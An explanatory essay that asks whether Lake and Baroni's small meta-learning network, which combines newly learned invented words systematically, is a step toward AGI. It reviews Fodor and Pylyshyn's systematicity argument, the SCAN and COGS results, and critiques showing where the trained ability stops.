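# Whether narrow systematic generalisation in small models is a step towards artificial general intelligence

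## The question and the ideas behind it

Systematic generalisation, or systematicity, is the ability to use known parts correctly in new combinations. A child who knows the word "twice" and learns what "skip" means can follow "skip twice" without further teaching. Since 1988 cognitive scientists have argued over whether artificial neural networks, the learning programs behind nearly all current AI, have this ability or could acquire it. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) reported that one small network had it. After special training, the network combined the newly learned words of an invented language about as accurately as human volunteers did. One reader who shared the paper in an online forum asked whether it was a step closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

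The answer depends on what "step" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) mean. A step can mean that a system now does more of what an AGI would have to do. It can also mean that a barrier has been removed, because networks turn out to be capable of something many people thought they could not do. The 2023 network handled only one kind of exercise, so by itself it made almost no progress in the first sense. The case for calling it a step therefore depends mostly on the second sense, and so on whether the barrier ever existed.

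### What "AGI" means

Most definitions of AGI measure either breadth or learning. On the breadth view, an AGI does what people do across most mental tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AGI to at least match the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It derives ten components from a psychological model of human intelligence and gives each a tenth of the total score. On this test, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its GPT-5 scored 57%. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has defined AGI more loosely as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do" (quoted in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, 2026). A network with a single skill would score near the bottom of any such scale. Under the ten-part scheme, a system that was perfect on one component and scored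 zero on the rest would earn 10%, and combining the words of an invented language is much less than a whole component.

The other view measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account what the system started with, how much experience it had and how hard the generalisation was. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) shows how far this departs from the breadth view. Chollet's definition compares the system with an ordinary person facing an unfamiliar puzzle, and measures how little data the learner needs, whatever its final score. His benchmarks, the ARC-AGI series, consist of such puzzles. By this measure the 2023 network looks more interesting, since it learned new words from a handful of examples, though the definition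 also counts a system's prior experience against it.

Some schemes mix the two. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 proposal by Morris and colleagues which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises, grades systems by depth of performance and by breadth, and counts learning new skills among the things a general system does. It recognises only two degrees of breadth, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to that in 2025 and proposed five levels instead, the fourth being mastery of most human task domains. The disagreement affects what can count as a step towards AGI. If a system can only be narrow or general, a narrow system that improves without becoming general has made no progress in breadth. Five levels leave room for partial progress, but a system climbs them by mastering more domains, which the 2023 network did not do.

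The definition of general intelligence is still unsettled. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) sorts the definitions into families and finds none of them workable alone. A large enough collection of narrow skills might nearly satisfy a breadth definition without having whatever the definition was meant to capture. Efficiency definitions have the opposite problem, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, because they may end up measuring skill at one class of puzzle. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* rejects both kinds because human cognition is not general either. The forum reader's question therefore needs two answers, one for each meaning.

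### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The supposed barrier dates from 1988, and understanding it requires a rough idea of what a neural network is. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each unit adds up the signals it receives and sends out a signal whose strength depends on the sum. Each connection has a weight, a number that strengthens or weakens the signals passing along it. The weights make up most of the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is the usual measure of its size. Training sets the parameters by changing them little by little until the network's outputs come close to the right answers.

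By the mid-1980s, researchers known as connectionists were proposing such networks as models of the mind. They meant to replace the "classical" picture, in which thinking resembles a conventional computer applying rules to symbols. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn defended the classical picture in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*.

They observed that no English speaker understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book could understand one and not the other, because any line of a phrase book can be learned without the rest. The same is true of thought, since anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Mental abilities come in clusters, and a theory of the mind ought to explain why.

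Symbol systems do explain systematicity. Suppose that English has a rule by which a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase make a sentence, and that "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases. Then anyone who has the rule and the words has all four of "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John", "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl". Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, restate the point with a toy language of exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A bare list of the four would be an adequate mechanism for speaking this language, and probably the most efficient one. But if every speaker has all four sentences, the list doesn't explain why no speaker has only three. They admit that a symbol system could have gaps too, but only if its rules include an extra restriction.

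Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network without gaps in its abilities is no easier to build than one with gaps. Suppose one unit stands for "P and Q and R" and another for "P and Q". The theorist's labels overlap, but the units themselves have no parts in common. One can connect them so that the network infers P from both or only from the first, and neither arrangement is more natural. The design therefore contains "nothing to prevent minds that are arbitrarily unsystematic". A connectionist may choose to build only networks without gaps, but must then explain how natural minds also come to be without them.

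Productivity, a separate property, is the ability to handle expressions longer or more deeply nested than any met in learning. The nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built adds clause after clause (a dog chased a cat, which had eaten a rat, which had lived in the house), but English speakers follow it easily and could follow one more clause just as easily. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought productivity was also evidence against networks, because a classical machine can have more memory without any change to its program, whereas adding units to a network makes it a different network. But this argument assumes that human ability is unlimited in principle, which the connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland would not accept. They pointed to sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which most people fail to understand. The argument from systematicity doesn't need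 that assumption, so the case rests mainly on it.

The argument included a large concession, that there was "no objection at all to networks as potential implementation models". A network might be the hardware on which a symbol system runs, much as circuits are the hardware for a computer program. Connectionists disliked this idea because it meant psychologists would learn nothing about thinking from their networks. *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) presents the problem as a dilemma, which it then disputes. According to the dilemma, a network whose representations have no inner structure merely associates and cannot account for much of cognition, while one whose representations do have structure merely implements a classical theory.

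Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that the critique assumed networks without structured representations, when connectionists had already made numerous attempts to supply them. Goodale and Mascarenhas recount that Paul Smolensky, one of the chief opponents, accepted that it takes ingenuity to give a network the systematicity that symbol systems have automatically, and proposed a way to do it. His method represents each role by one list of numbers and each occupant by another, multiplies role by occupant using an operation called the tensor product, and adds the results. "John loves the girl" becomes lover ⊗ John + loved ⊗ girl, and swapping the occupants gives "The girl loves John" from the same components. Other critics held that human abilities are less rule-like than the argument supposes.

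Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that a single systematic network would prove nothing against Fodor and Pylyshyn, who never set limits on what a network could implement. A training method that reliably produced such networks, however, would contradict the pair's main criticism. Goodale and Mascarenhas also want to know why the method guarantees systematicity, because for them the dispute was always about explaining it. That seems a fair demand for psychology, but it matters much less for AGI, since an engineer can accept a network that works for reasons nobody understands. Read strictly, then, the 1988 argument was never a barrier to AGI. It becomes one only with the further premise that networks trained in the ordinary way will have gaps in their systematicity in practice, which experiments can test.

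### The SCAN experiment

Researchers test what a network has learned using examples kept out of its training. The training examples come from a range of cases called the training distribution, and the test examples come from a test distribution. A test is in distribution when the two match, and out of distribution when its cases are of a kind that the training distribution did not include. High scores are much harder to achieve on out-of-distribution tests.

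Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, devised a task called SCAN that let them control the difference. The task is to turn commands in simplified English into sequences of actions. "Jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes two left turns, a jump and three walks. SCAN has 13 words, six actions and 20,910 commands. Lake and Baroni used recurrent networks, then the standard design for such work. One network takes in the command word by word and condenses it into a set of numbers, from which a second network produces the actions one at a time. They tried 180 variants on each test, with five training runs per variant, and reported results for both the variant that did best on that test and the one that did best overall.

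The first test used a random 80% of the commands for training and the other 20% for testing. The best variant on this test got 99.8% of the test commands right, and the variant that did best overall got 99.7%. The latter still got about 93% right when trained on only 4% of the commands. These scores are impressive, but a random split is an easy test because nearly every piece of a test command also appears in training.

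The second test measured productivity. The networks trained on every command that needs up to 22 actions, then were tested on commands that need between 24 and 48. Accuracy fell to 20.8% for the best variant on this test and 13.8% for the variant that did best overall, partly because the networks stopped too soon. When the experimenters supplied the correct length, the best variant rose to 60.2%, still far from mastery even though the training commands had fully illustrated the rules.

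The third test was like the child's "skip twice" example. Training included "walk", "run" and "look" in all their combinations, but "jump" only by itself, repeated until it made up about a tenth of training trials. The test commands combined "jump" with other words, as in "jump twice" and "jump opposite left and run twice". The best variant on this test got 1.2% right, and the variant that did best overall got 0.08%.

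The same procedure with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave 90.3% and 90.0%. The command "walk left" calls for a left turn followed by a step, so the left-turn action occurred throughout the training outputs even though the phrase "turn left" did not, whereas the jump action occurred only with its own command. The network's internal representation of "jump" was correspondingly isolated. On a measure of similarity where 1 means the same direction, it scored no higher than 0.15 with any other command, while "run" scored 0.73 with "look". Adding combined commands with "jump" to the training data raised accuracy gradually, to 38.3% with eight of them and 88.4% with 32.

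Even with "turn left", where the network succeeded overall, it handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". Fodor and Pylyshyn said no mind has this kind of gap. A small trial in English-to-French translation had a similar result. After a thousand repetitions of "I am daxy", where "daxy" is an invented adjective, the network correctly translated only one of eight simple variations on the sentence. It translated all eight correctly for "tired", which appeared in many contexts in the training data.

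Lake and Baroni conceded that one could dismiss these results because the training and test data came from different distributions, which machine learning textbooks warn against. They answered that the difference is only superficial. The training and test commands look much alike to anyone who has learned the rule that "x twice" means doing x two times. The training data held enough evidence for this rule, which people do learn, but the networks had not learned it.

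The remedies they suggested included meta-learning, or "learning to learn", and building more structure into the networks. A network ordinarily trains on one fixed task, but in meta-learning it trains on many small ones, called episodes. Each episode has its own hidden rules, a few study examples and some queries that follow the same rules. To do well across episodes, the network must learn parameters that let it work out an unfamiliar task from its examples. For the 2023 network, Lake and Baroni chose meta-learning and added no symbolic machinery. They also replaced the recurrent design with a transformer, the design used in large language models, which takes in all the words of its input together and computes how much each word should draw on every other.

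## How a small network was trained to combine new words

Lake and Baroni call their training method meta-learning for compositionality, or MLC. Each training episode has its own miniature language, in which instructions stand for rows of coloured circles. Words change meaning from one episode to the next. "Dax" may mean red in one, green in another and a command to repeat something in a third, so memorising its meanings is useless. *Compositional-ARC* (2025), which applies the method to spatial puzzles, gives this as the reason for changing the grammar so often.

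### A worked example

Lake and Baroni tested both people and networks on a language of seven words. Four name colours: "dax" is red, "wif" is green, "lug" is blue, and "zup" is a fourth colour, say yellow. The other three are mathematical functions that take the meanings of neighbouring words and produce a new meaning. "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red. "Blicket" goes between two colour words and alternates them, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps what is on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red.

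Write M( ) for "the meaning of", u for a single colour word and x for an expression of any length. The three rules are then:

- M(u₁ fep) = M(u₁) M(u₁) M(u₁)
- M(u₁ blicket u₂) = M(u₁) M(u₂) M(u₁)
- M(x₁ kiki x₂) = M(x₂) M(x₁)

The difference between u and x settles how to read a longer instruction such as "wif blicket dax kiki lug". "Blicket" can take only the single words next to it, whereas "kiki" can take everything to its left and everything to its right. The derivation goes as follows:

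1. "Kiki" swaps its two sides, which gives M(lug) M(wif blicket dax).
2. "Lug" is blue, which leaves M(wif blicket dax) to work out.
3. "Blicket" alternates its two words, which gives M(wif) M(dax) M(wif), or green, red, green.
4. The whole instruction therefore means blue, green, red, green.

Applying "blicket" last would give green, blue, red, green instead. The study examples rule out that reading because they include this instruction and its answer.

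Lake and Baroni print all 14 study examples in their supplement. Four show a colour word alone, six use one function, and four combine two functions. "Zup" occurs only once, by itself, as "jump" did in the 2018 SCAN experiment, yet all ten queries use it. One of the hardest queries is "zup blicket wif kiki dax fep". "Kiki" moves "dax fep" to the front, so the answer is six circles: red, red, red, yellow, green, yellow. No study example has more than four circles.

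### Generating the languages

A computer program creates each training language by drawing a random grammar from a stock of eight words and six colours. Four rules pair a word with a colour. Three more define functions. For each function, the program picks a word as its name, gives it one or two arguments, decides whether each argument must be a single colour word or can be any expression, and writes a random output pattern with up to eight places. One such rule in Lake and Baroni is M(u₁ lug x₁) = M(x₁) M(u₁) M(x₁) M(u₁) M(u₁), which is not a natural meaning for a word. The last rule, which is the same in every grammar, joins the meanings of neighbouring expressions from left to right.

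The program uses the grammar to generate up to 14 study examples and 10 queries, each with at most eight words and eight circles. The network never receives the grammar. Lake and Baroni made 100,000 training episodes this way, plus 200 validation episodes with other grammars to check progress. They excluded the grammar used in the human experiment from both sets, including versions with the words and colours swapped.

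Most of the "new" grammars in the validation episodes used familiar combinations of rules. Woydt and colleagues compared these episodes with the training episodes, ignoring which word named which function, and found that in 179 of the 200, the same combination of three function rules had already occurred in training. The average score of 95.3% on the validation episodes therefore mostly measures how well the network applied familiar rules with unfamiliar vocabulary. Lake and Baroni also ran a harder check with 26 function rules that no training episode had used, each with the maximum of eight places in its output. The three most capable versions of the network applied these rules correctly more than 99% of the time. The network did therefore learn rules that it could not have memorised, though they came from the same template as the training rules.

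### The network and its objective

The network is a standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters. It has a three-layer encoder, which takes in the input, and a three-layer decoder, which produces the answer. *Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning* (Lake, 2019) described an earlier version of the method, which used recurrent networks with a purpose-built external memory. The 2023 network has no such memory. Its encoder receives a single query followed by all the study examples, joined into one string with special marks between them. The decoder then produces the circles one at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every colour and to stopping.

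Training compares these probabilities with the target answer and adjusts the parameters to reduce the following quantity:

L(θ) = E_G [ E_(x, y) [ −log P(y | x, S; θ) ] ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, G for a randomly drawn grammar and S for the study examples that the program generated from it. A query is x and its target answer is y. P(y | x, S; θ) is the probability that the network assigns to the target answer, given the query and the study examples. The negative logarithm turns this probability into a loss, which is zero at a probability of 1, about 0.1 at 0.9 and 2.3 at 0.1. Each E is an average, the inner one over the queries in an episode and the outer one over grammars, so L(θ) is the expected loss on a random query from a random grammar.

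The formula can also be used for tasks other than invented languages. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, a survey by Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020), defines learning to learn as minimising expected loss over a distribution of tasks. In practice, the outer average is taken over the 100,000 stored episodes. The computer processes them in batches of 25, adjusts the parameters after each batch, and goes through the whole collection 50 times.

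During training, every study example also serves as a query, so the network also practises finding the matching example in its input and copying the answer. This exercise was important for training to succeed. Lake had introduced it in 2019 because a network may otherwise need extra help learning to use its memory.

The network's weights stay frozen after training, so a new language reaches it only through its input, and it retains nothing of the language once that input is gone. Goodale and Mascarenhas think "pretraining" would be a better name than "meta-learning" for this reason. In model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a well-known alternative, training finds a good starting point and the network then adjusts its parameters to each new task. MLC puts a whole episode into one input and has only a single level of learning. Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial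 neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, see this as an advantage, since MAML learns only where to start, whereas a network like theirs learns the entire learning procedure. Both sides agree that the network's quick learning at test time depends on very long practice. That practice covered 100,000 languages, which Chollet's definition counts against the network as prior experience.

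### What happens inside such a network

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, examined whether a similar but smaller network followed rules or relied on associations that only looked like rule-following. The network had two layers in each half. After training on 10,000 episodes, it answered 98% of 2,000 held-out episodes correctly. The researchers traced its answers to a handful of attention heads, the components of a transformer that determine which symbols draw information from which others.

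The procedure they found can be illustrated with the words from the example above. Suppose the query is "lug blicket wif" and the study examples include "lug" (blue), "wif" (green) and "wif blicket dax" (green, red, green).

1. Each colour word in the study examples picks up its position in the query. "Lug" is first there and "wif" is third.
2. Each colour picks up the position of its word, so that blue now carries "first" and green carries "third".
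3. In the example of "blicket", each circle of the answer picks up the position of the word it came from. The pattern is first, third, first.
4. The decoder goes through this pattern from left to right, starting with "first".
5. It looks for the colour that carries the same position in the query, finds blue, and outputs it. Repeating the last two steps gives blue, green, blue.

This amounts to turning an example into a template and filling it with new contents, which is close to what a classical rule with variables does. When Tang and colleagues disabled the heads that pass on a word's position in the query, the later stages no longer had that information, and when they edited the network's internal signals, its answers changed as the account predicted. But each of their queries had only one function, so the circuit doesn't show how the 2023 network handles the more interesting case of nested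 instructions, in which one function works on the output of another.

### The comparison with people

The human data predate the network and come from *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions* (Lake, Linzen and Baroni, 2019), which recruited 30 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants learned each function from two demonstrations, then moved on to combinations of functions. The study examples stayed on the screen so that nobody had to rely on memory, and each participant had a different assignment of words to meanings. The researchers excluded five people who failed attention checks. They also excluded 13% of the remaining data because it came from stages in which a participant had not got through the study phase.

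The remaining 25 participants gave exactly the right sequence 80.7% of the time. Random guessing would be right 2.8% of the time when the answer had two circles, and much less often when it had more. Only two queries had answers longer than any in the study examples, both with six circles. The 20 people who reached that stage got 29 of 40 answers right (72.5%). Without any exclusions, overall accuracy was 72.0%. "Human-level" in this experiment therefore means the level of attentive online workers who had worked on the task for an average of 23 minutes.

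To get an answer from the network, one can either always take the most probable circle or draw each circle at random according to the probabilities, which gives varied answers, as a group of people would. Lake and Baroni drew random answers for the comparison with people. The network was right in 82.4% of them, and in 77.8% of those that called for longer outputs. When the most probable circle was always taken, it was right in 100% of cases.

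The 100% comes from the best of ten training runs, which differed in their random starting points and other chance factors. Lake and Baroni picked this run because it gave the highest probability to the correct answers on the test itself, so the figure shows what the method can achieve but is a poor guide to its usual performance. The supplement gives a fairer figure, an average of 92.9% across the ten runs (standard deviation 8.2 points), which is still well above the human average.

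Without meta-learning, the same transformer scored 0% in all ten runs. Lake and Baroni trained it in the ordinary way on the 14 study examples, and even chose its best parameters by looking at the test queries, an advantage they gave no other model. In the 2019 study, no recurrent network exceeded 2.5%. The success clearly came from the practice episodes rather than from the transformer design alone.

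### Mistakes by design

People's wrong answers followed patterns. In 24.4% of their errors, they translated word by word, giving each word one circle as if there were no functions. Among the errors on instructions with "kiki", 23.3% kept the order of the words where "kiki" calls for reversing it. Lake and Baroni wanted to model human behaviour, including its mistakes, so they trained the full version of MLC on some wrong answers too. The target answer was correct in 80% of cases. Otherwise, it was equally likely to be a word-by-word translation or the result of applying the rules with a 50% chance of switching the arguments of each two-argument function.

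The network was right 82.4% of the time when it drew answers at random according to their probabilities, and 100% of the time when it gave its most probable answer, because it had learned to give most of the probability to the correct answer and some to the errors people make. The 82.4% is close to the human 80.7% because Lake and Baroni set the proportion of correct targets to match people's answers, so the similarity is not a discovery. Goodale and Mascarenhas similarly object that a network trained on this kind of task and tuned to human answers could hardly fail to resemble them. Some of the resemblance was not set in advance, however. Queries that were harder for people were generally harder for the network too, with a correlation of 0.79 over the ten queries. The types of error matched less closely. Word-by-word translations made up 56.3% of the network's errors, more than twice the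 human share.

For a more exact comparison, Lake and Baroni measured how well seven models predicted people's answers. A model's log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it assigns to those answers. The values are negative, and values closer to zero mean better predictions. Every model allowed for some answers being random slips.

The comparison also covered a second task, in which 29 other participants saw seven instructions made of unknown words and had to guess their meanings without any examples. The task had no right answers and was meant to reveal people's assumptions. The answers of 17 of the 29 participants were consistent with three assumptions: each word stands for one circle, the circles follow the order of the words, and different instructions have different meanings. For this task, Lake and Baroni trained transformers on the guesses of some participants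 and tested them on the guesses of others.

| Model | Learning from examples | Open-ended task |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: all symbols equally likely | −1,926.5 | −1,547.0 |
| Symbol system with the correct grammar | −538.8 | – |
| Symbol system with the correct grammar and human biases | −357.2 | −1,008.5 |
| Transformer without meta-learning | −1,264.7 | – |
| MLC, practice in copying only | −1,586.4 | −1,341.4 |
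| MLC, correct answers only | −496.9 | −1,218.3 |
| MLC, full version | −358.1 | −693.1 |
| MLC, trained on both tasks together | −349.2 | −635.7 |

For the open-ended task, the symbol system used the three assumptions in place of a grammar.

When people learn from examples, the full version of MLC and the symbol system with human biases predict their responses equally well. The two are less than one point apart, and Lake and Baroni treat differences of less than eight points as negligible here. They call the tie natural because they had built the same rules and mistakes into both. The version of MLC trained on both tasks is only eight points ahead of the symbol system. This part of the experiment shows that a network can do as well as a symbol system that starts out with the correct grammar, but it gives no reason to think that the network is more like people than the symbol system is.

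On the open-ended task, the network fit people's guesses better than the symbol system did, by more than 300 points. But the network had learned from the guesses of 23 or 24 people before predicting the rest, while the symbol system had only the three assumptions to work with. The network's advantage is that it can learn regularities in the data that nobody thought to write down, which makes it a valuable tool for psychologists. This matters little for the question of general intelligence, because an AGI would not need to match human guesses more closely.

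### SCAN and COGS

Imitating people plays no part in standard benchmarks, where a program generates the data and only correct answers count. Lake and Baroni returned to one of these, SCAN, whose "add jump" test their recurrent networks had failed in 2018. SCAN has one fixed language, so they had to make episodes from it. For each episode they drew ten study examples and two queries from the SCAN training data, and one query was a copy of a study example. In 95% of episodes they shuffled word meanings, so that "walk" might call for a jump and "left" for a look. Words like "twice" and "and" always kept their meanings, so the network could store those meanings in its weights. At test every word had its original meaning, and one study example always showed that "jump" means JUMP.

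COGS is a similar benchmark with sentences closer to ordinary English. The network must translate a sentence such as "A balloon was drawn by Emma" into a logical formula stating that there is a balloon, that someone drew it and that Emma did the drawing. COGS tests 21 kinds of generalisation. In 18, the difficulty lies in the words, often a noun or verb that occurred only once in training, while the other three involve difficult sentence structures. For COGS, Lake and Baroni shuffled meanings within classes of words, such as the 406 common nouns and the 103 proper names.

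The table gives the percentage of wrong answers, averaged over five runs. The "simple" tests are in distribution.

| Test | Without meta-learning | With MLC |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, simple | 0.00% | 0.02% |
| SCAN, "add jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 100.00% | 0.06% |
| COGS, simple | 0.12% | 0.34% |
| COGS, 18 kinds of word generalisation | 6.08% | 0.87% |

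MLC raised accuracy on "add jump" from almost zero to almost perfect with the same transformer and the same source of data. The improvement on COGS was smaller in absolute terms because an ordinary transformer already got about 94% right. These gains were on tests of new words and new combinations of known words, but MLC failed the tests in both benchmarks that require longer outputs or more complex structures.

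The shuffling contributes a good deal to the SCAN result. It turns "walk twice" into "jump twice" in some episodes, so the network does practise "jump" in combinations, though the word's meaning changes from one episode to the next. Lake observed that training in the 2019 version familiarised the network with all the test instructions, but not with a complete set of their correct answers. For COGS, Lake and Baroni chose the word classes with the benchmark's harder cases in mind. The network must still infer the current meaning of "jump" from its study examples, so this is not cheating, but the practice was designed by people who knew what kind of generalisation would be tested.

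### What Lake and Baroni concluded

Lake and Baroni conclude, in answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn, that neural networks can achieve human-like systematicity "when optimized for their compositional skills". They credit the network's systematicity entirely to training, and in their view networks failed earlier tests because ordinary training did not require it. Irie and Lake extend this into a general diagnosis they call the problem of incentive and practice. Training on a fixed set of sentences does not reward a network for being able to combine a new word with old ones, so its failure to do so is weak evidence of what it could learn. They apply the same reasoning to other old criticisms of networks, such as that they tend to forget one task while learning another. They concede that people usually have to design the practice episodes by hand, and that networks trained this way generalise well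 only within the range of what they have practised.

The experiments support the conclusion for the kinds of combination that Lake and Baroni trained the network to make. The conclusion is much more tentative as an account of how people acquire the ability. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that no child practises on thousands of artificial grammars and say they are modelling the skills of adults, though they think experience may sharpen children's skills in a comparable way. Baroni goes further in *Can neural networks learn fast, like children do?*, a short piece for ICREA, the Catalan research institution where he works. He presents the method as one that lets language systems "such as ChatGPT" learn compositionally as children do. The 2023 paper only proposes trying this, by alternating the usual training of a large language model with MLC episodes.

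Lake and Baroni never mention AGI in the paper. In the supplement, they compare their network with GPT-4 and describe the network's capabilities as "more specialist".

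## Where the trained ability stops

Lake and Baroni acknowledge the main limit of MLC, which is that it does not, on its own, enable a standard network to handle kinds of episodes that training left out. The method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if its queries go well beyond its study examples. In the test they gave to people, for example, the combinations with "zup" are new within the episode, but the episode is much like the 100,000 training episodes.

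### Rules inside and outside the boundary

Two possible meanings for the word "fep" show where the boundary lies. In the notation of the earlier worked example, they are:

- Inside: M(u₁ fep u₂) = M(u₂) M(u₂) M(u₂) M(u₁) M(u₂) M(u₂) M(u₁) M(u₂)
- Outside: M(u₁ fep) = M(u₁)

Under the first rule, "dax fep wif" means green, green, green, red, green, green, red, green. Lake and Baroni kept this rule and 25 others out of training, and their best networks still applied them correctly more than 99% of the time. Under the second rule, "fep" does nothing, so "dax fep" means red. Most people would surely find the second rule easier, but the network couldn't learn it when Goodale and Mascarenhas tested it. The program that generates the training languages only makes functions with two to eight places in their output. The first rule's output is complicated but within that range, while the second rule's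 has only one place.

Goodale and Mascarenhas first circulated their reply to Lake and Baroni in 2023 and have since extended it. They tested the version of the network trained only on correct answers. They kept the language from the human experiment but changed "fep" from "repeat three times" to "repeat n times". The network could learn the rule for n from 2 to 8, though less well as n increased. It failed at 1 and 9, even when the query was identical to a study example and it only had to copy the answer from its input.

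The failure at 9 is weak evidence, because no training answer had more than eight circles. According to Woydt and colleagues, the set-up doesn't allow longer answers. The same limit may explain part of the decline between 2 and 8. In the original test, four of the five queries containing "fep" combine it with other functions, so their answers are one or three circles longer than n. At n = 8, they need nine or eleven circles. Goodale and Mascarenhas attribute the decline to the rarity of long rules in training, which may well contribute. The failure at 1 is harder to attribute to the length limit, because its answers are all short.

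They also trained new networks on different mixtures of rules. A network trained on Lake and Baroni's own mixture reproduced the pattern of the released one. When they left out rules of length four, the new network couldn't reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, although its training included shorter and longer rules. When they made all lengths from two to eight equally common, the new network struggled to generalise at all.

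The 99% came from 26 rules that were new arrangements of a familiar number of places, and the network had learned to read an arrangement off an example. These experiments show that it had not learned the more general idea that a function can repeat its argument any number of times. This is a serious limitation for the AGI question, because the designer of the practice episodes must anticipate even small variations, such as a length missing from practice.

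### Longer answers and new symbols

MLC shows the same limit on SCAN and COGS. Lake and Baroni report that it got every command in SCAN's length test wrong, although their 2018 recurrent networks had got some right without meta-learning. MLC also had a 100% error rate on the three kinds of COGS test that involve new and more complex sentence structures.

The design of the practice episodes explains these failures. Shuffling word meanings never makes a SCAN command longer, and in COGS it leaves sentence structure mostly unchanged. The practice therefore taught the network to handle new words, but the failed tests required it to handle greater length or new sentence structures.

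The network did better with longer answers in the invented language, at least matching people on queries that needed more circles than any study example had. Lake and Baroni suggest that the right practice could therefore produce productivity as well as systematicity. But training had included answers of up to eight circles, so the network had already practised answers of the lengths tested. The result fits their own account of where the trained ability stops and is little evidence that it can extend further.

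However, productivity may be the wrong standard for judging the method. Even Woydt and colleagues, who criticise the method severely, would not dismiss a network just because it fails on very long or deeply nested instructions, since every current transformer fails at some point. They care more about whether the network finds the rules and applies them consistently.

Another limitation is that the network can answer only with its six colours. If a study example introduced a seventh, a person could use it immediately, but the network could not produce it. Lake and Baroni suggest adding a pointer, a component that lets a network copy items from its input into its answer. Goodale and Mascarenhas think the problem is more basic, because a network whose weights stay frozen after training cannot learn to represent any new symbol, even as input. They contrast it with a network that Thomas McCoy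 and Thomas Griffiths trained by MAML, which adjusts a network's weights again for each new task. That network was trained on artificial languages with a small vocabulary and then learned from English text made up entirely of new words. A larger vocabulary or a pointer might fix the fault in Lake and Baroni's network, so the fault is evidence about this design more than about neural networks in general.

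The boundary also affects how closely the network resembles people. Lake and Baroni asked 22 participants questions such as what "zup" might mean if "dax" means red. People tend to assume that a new word has a new meaning, but the participants relied on this assumption less when they had seen counterexamples or when more colours were available. Overall, 68.2% of their answers followed it. The network trained on both of the earlier tasks followed it in 98.0% of its answers, almost regardless of the circumstances. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that the test was unfair, since the network could not account for the number of available colours. When they trained a network on the participants' answers, the figure fell to 68.6%, but that network was reproducing data it had already seen.

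### The episode in which "twice" became "thrice"

Lake and Baroni predicted failures outside the boundary. Woydt and colleagues looked for failures inside it by having the network answer every query in the 200 validation episodes ten times. Most of these episodes should have been easy, since 179 of them reused familiar combinations of function rules. In the three worst episodes, the network was right only 41%, 52% and 54% of the time.

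The worst was episode 133. Two of its invented words are functions that repeat whatever comes before them, one twice and the other three times, so it is easier to call them "twice" and "thrice". Several study examples show "thrice" by itself with a colour. Only one contains "twice", and it contains "thrice" as well: a colour word followed by "thrice" and then "twice", with an answer of six circles. The meaning of "twice" can be worked out as follows:

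1. The other examples show that a colour followed by "thrice" gives three circles.
2. Adding "twice" turns three circles into six, so "twice" doubles what comes before it.
3. A colour followed by "twice" alone must therefore give two circles.

The network tended to treat "twice" as if it meant "thrice". That reading conflicts with the study example, which would then need nine circles.

How much this proves depends partly on which network Woydt and colleagues tested, because Lake and Baroni deliberately trained some versions to make mistakes. Woydt and colleagues used a file called "net-BIML-top", whereas Goodale and Mascarenhas used "net-BIML-algebraic-top", the version trained only on correct answers. The names suggest that Woydt and colleagues had the full version, which was trained to make such mistakes. The stated purpose of Lake's archived code, *brendenlake/MLC*, is "modeling human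 behavior", which fits this reading but doesn't confirm it.

If the network had given the same answer every time to each of the ten queries, its success rate over ten repetitions would have been a multiple of 10%. It was 41%, so the answers varied between repetitions, probably because the network drew them at random according to their probabilities. A full version that does this gets up to about a fifth of its answers wrong by design, so the 41% should be compared with about 80% rather than 100%.

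Even so, the deliberate errors cannot explain a score of 41%. If the network had an 80% chance of being right each time, it would typically score within about four points of 80% over 100 answers, and the worst of 200 such episodes would probably score around 70%.

The mistake also isn't one of the two kinds the network had practised, which were translating word by word and switching arguments. Translating "red twice" word by word gives two circles, and "twice" has only one argument, so there is nothing to switch. Neither procedure would turn "twice" into "thrice", so the network did fail to work out the rule.

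Whether such failures are common is much less clear. Woydt and colleagues describe the worst three of 200 episodes (1.5%), whereas Lake and Baroni report that a typical run averaged 95.3% across the validation episodes. The two figures are not strictly comparable if the 95.3% comes from taking the network's most probable answers, but the worst episodes are clearly not representative. They refute the claim that the training guarantees systematic behaviour but do little to refute the weaker claim that it usually produces it.

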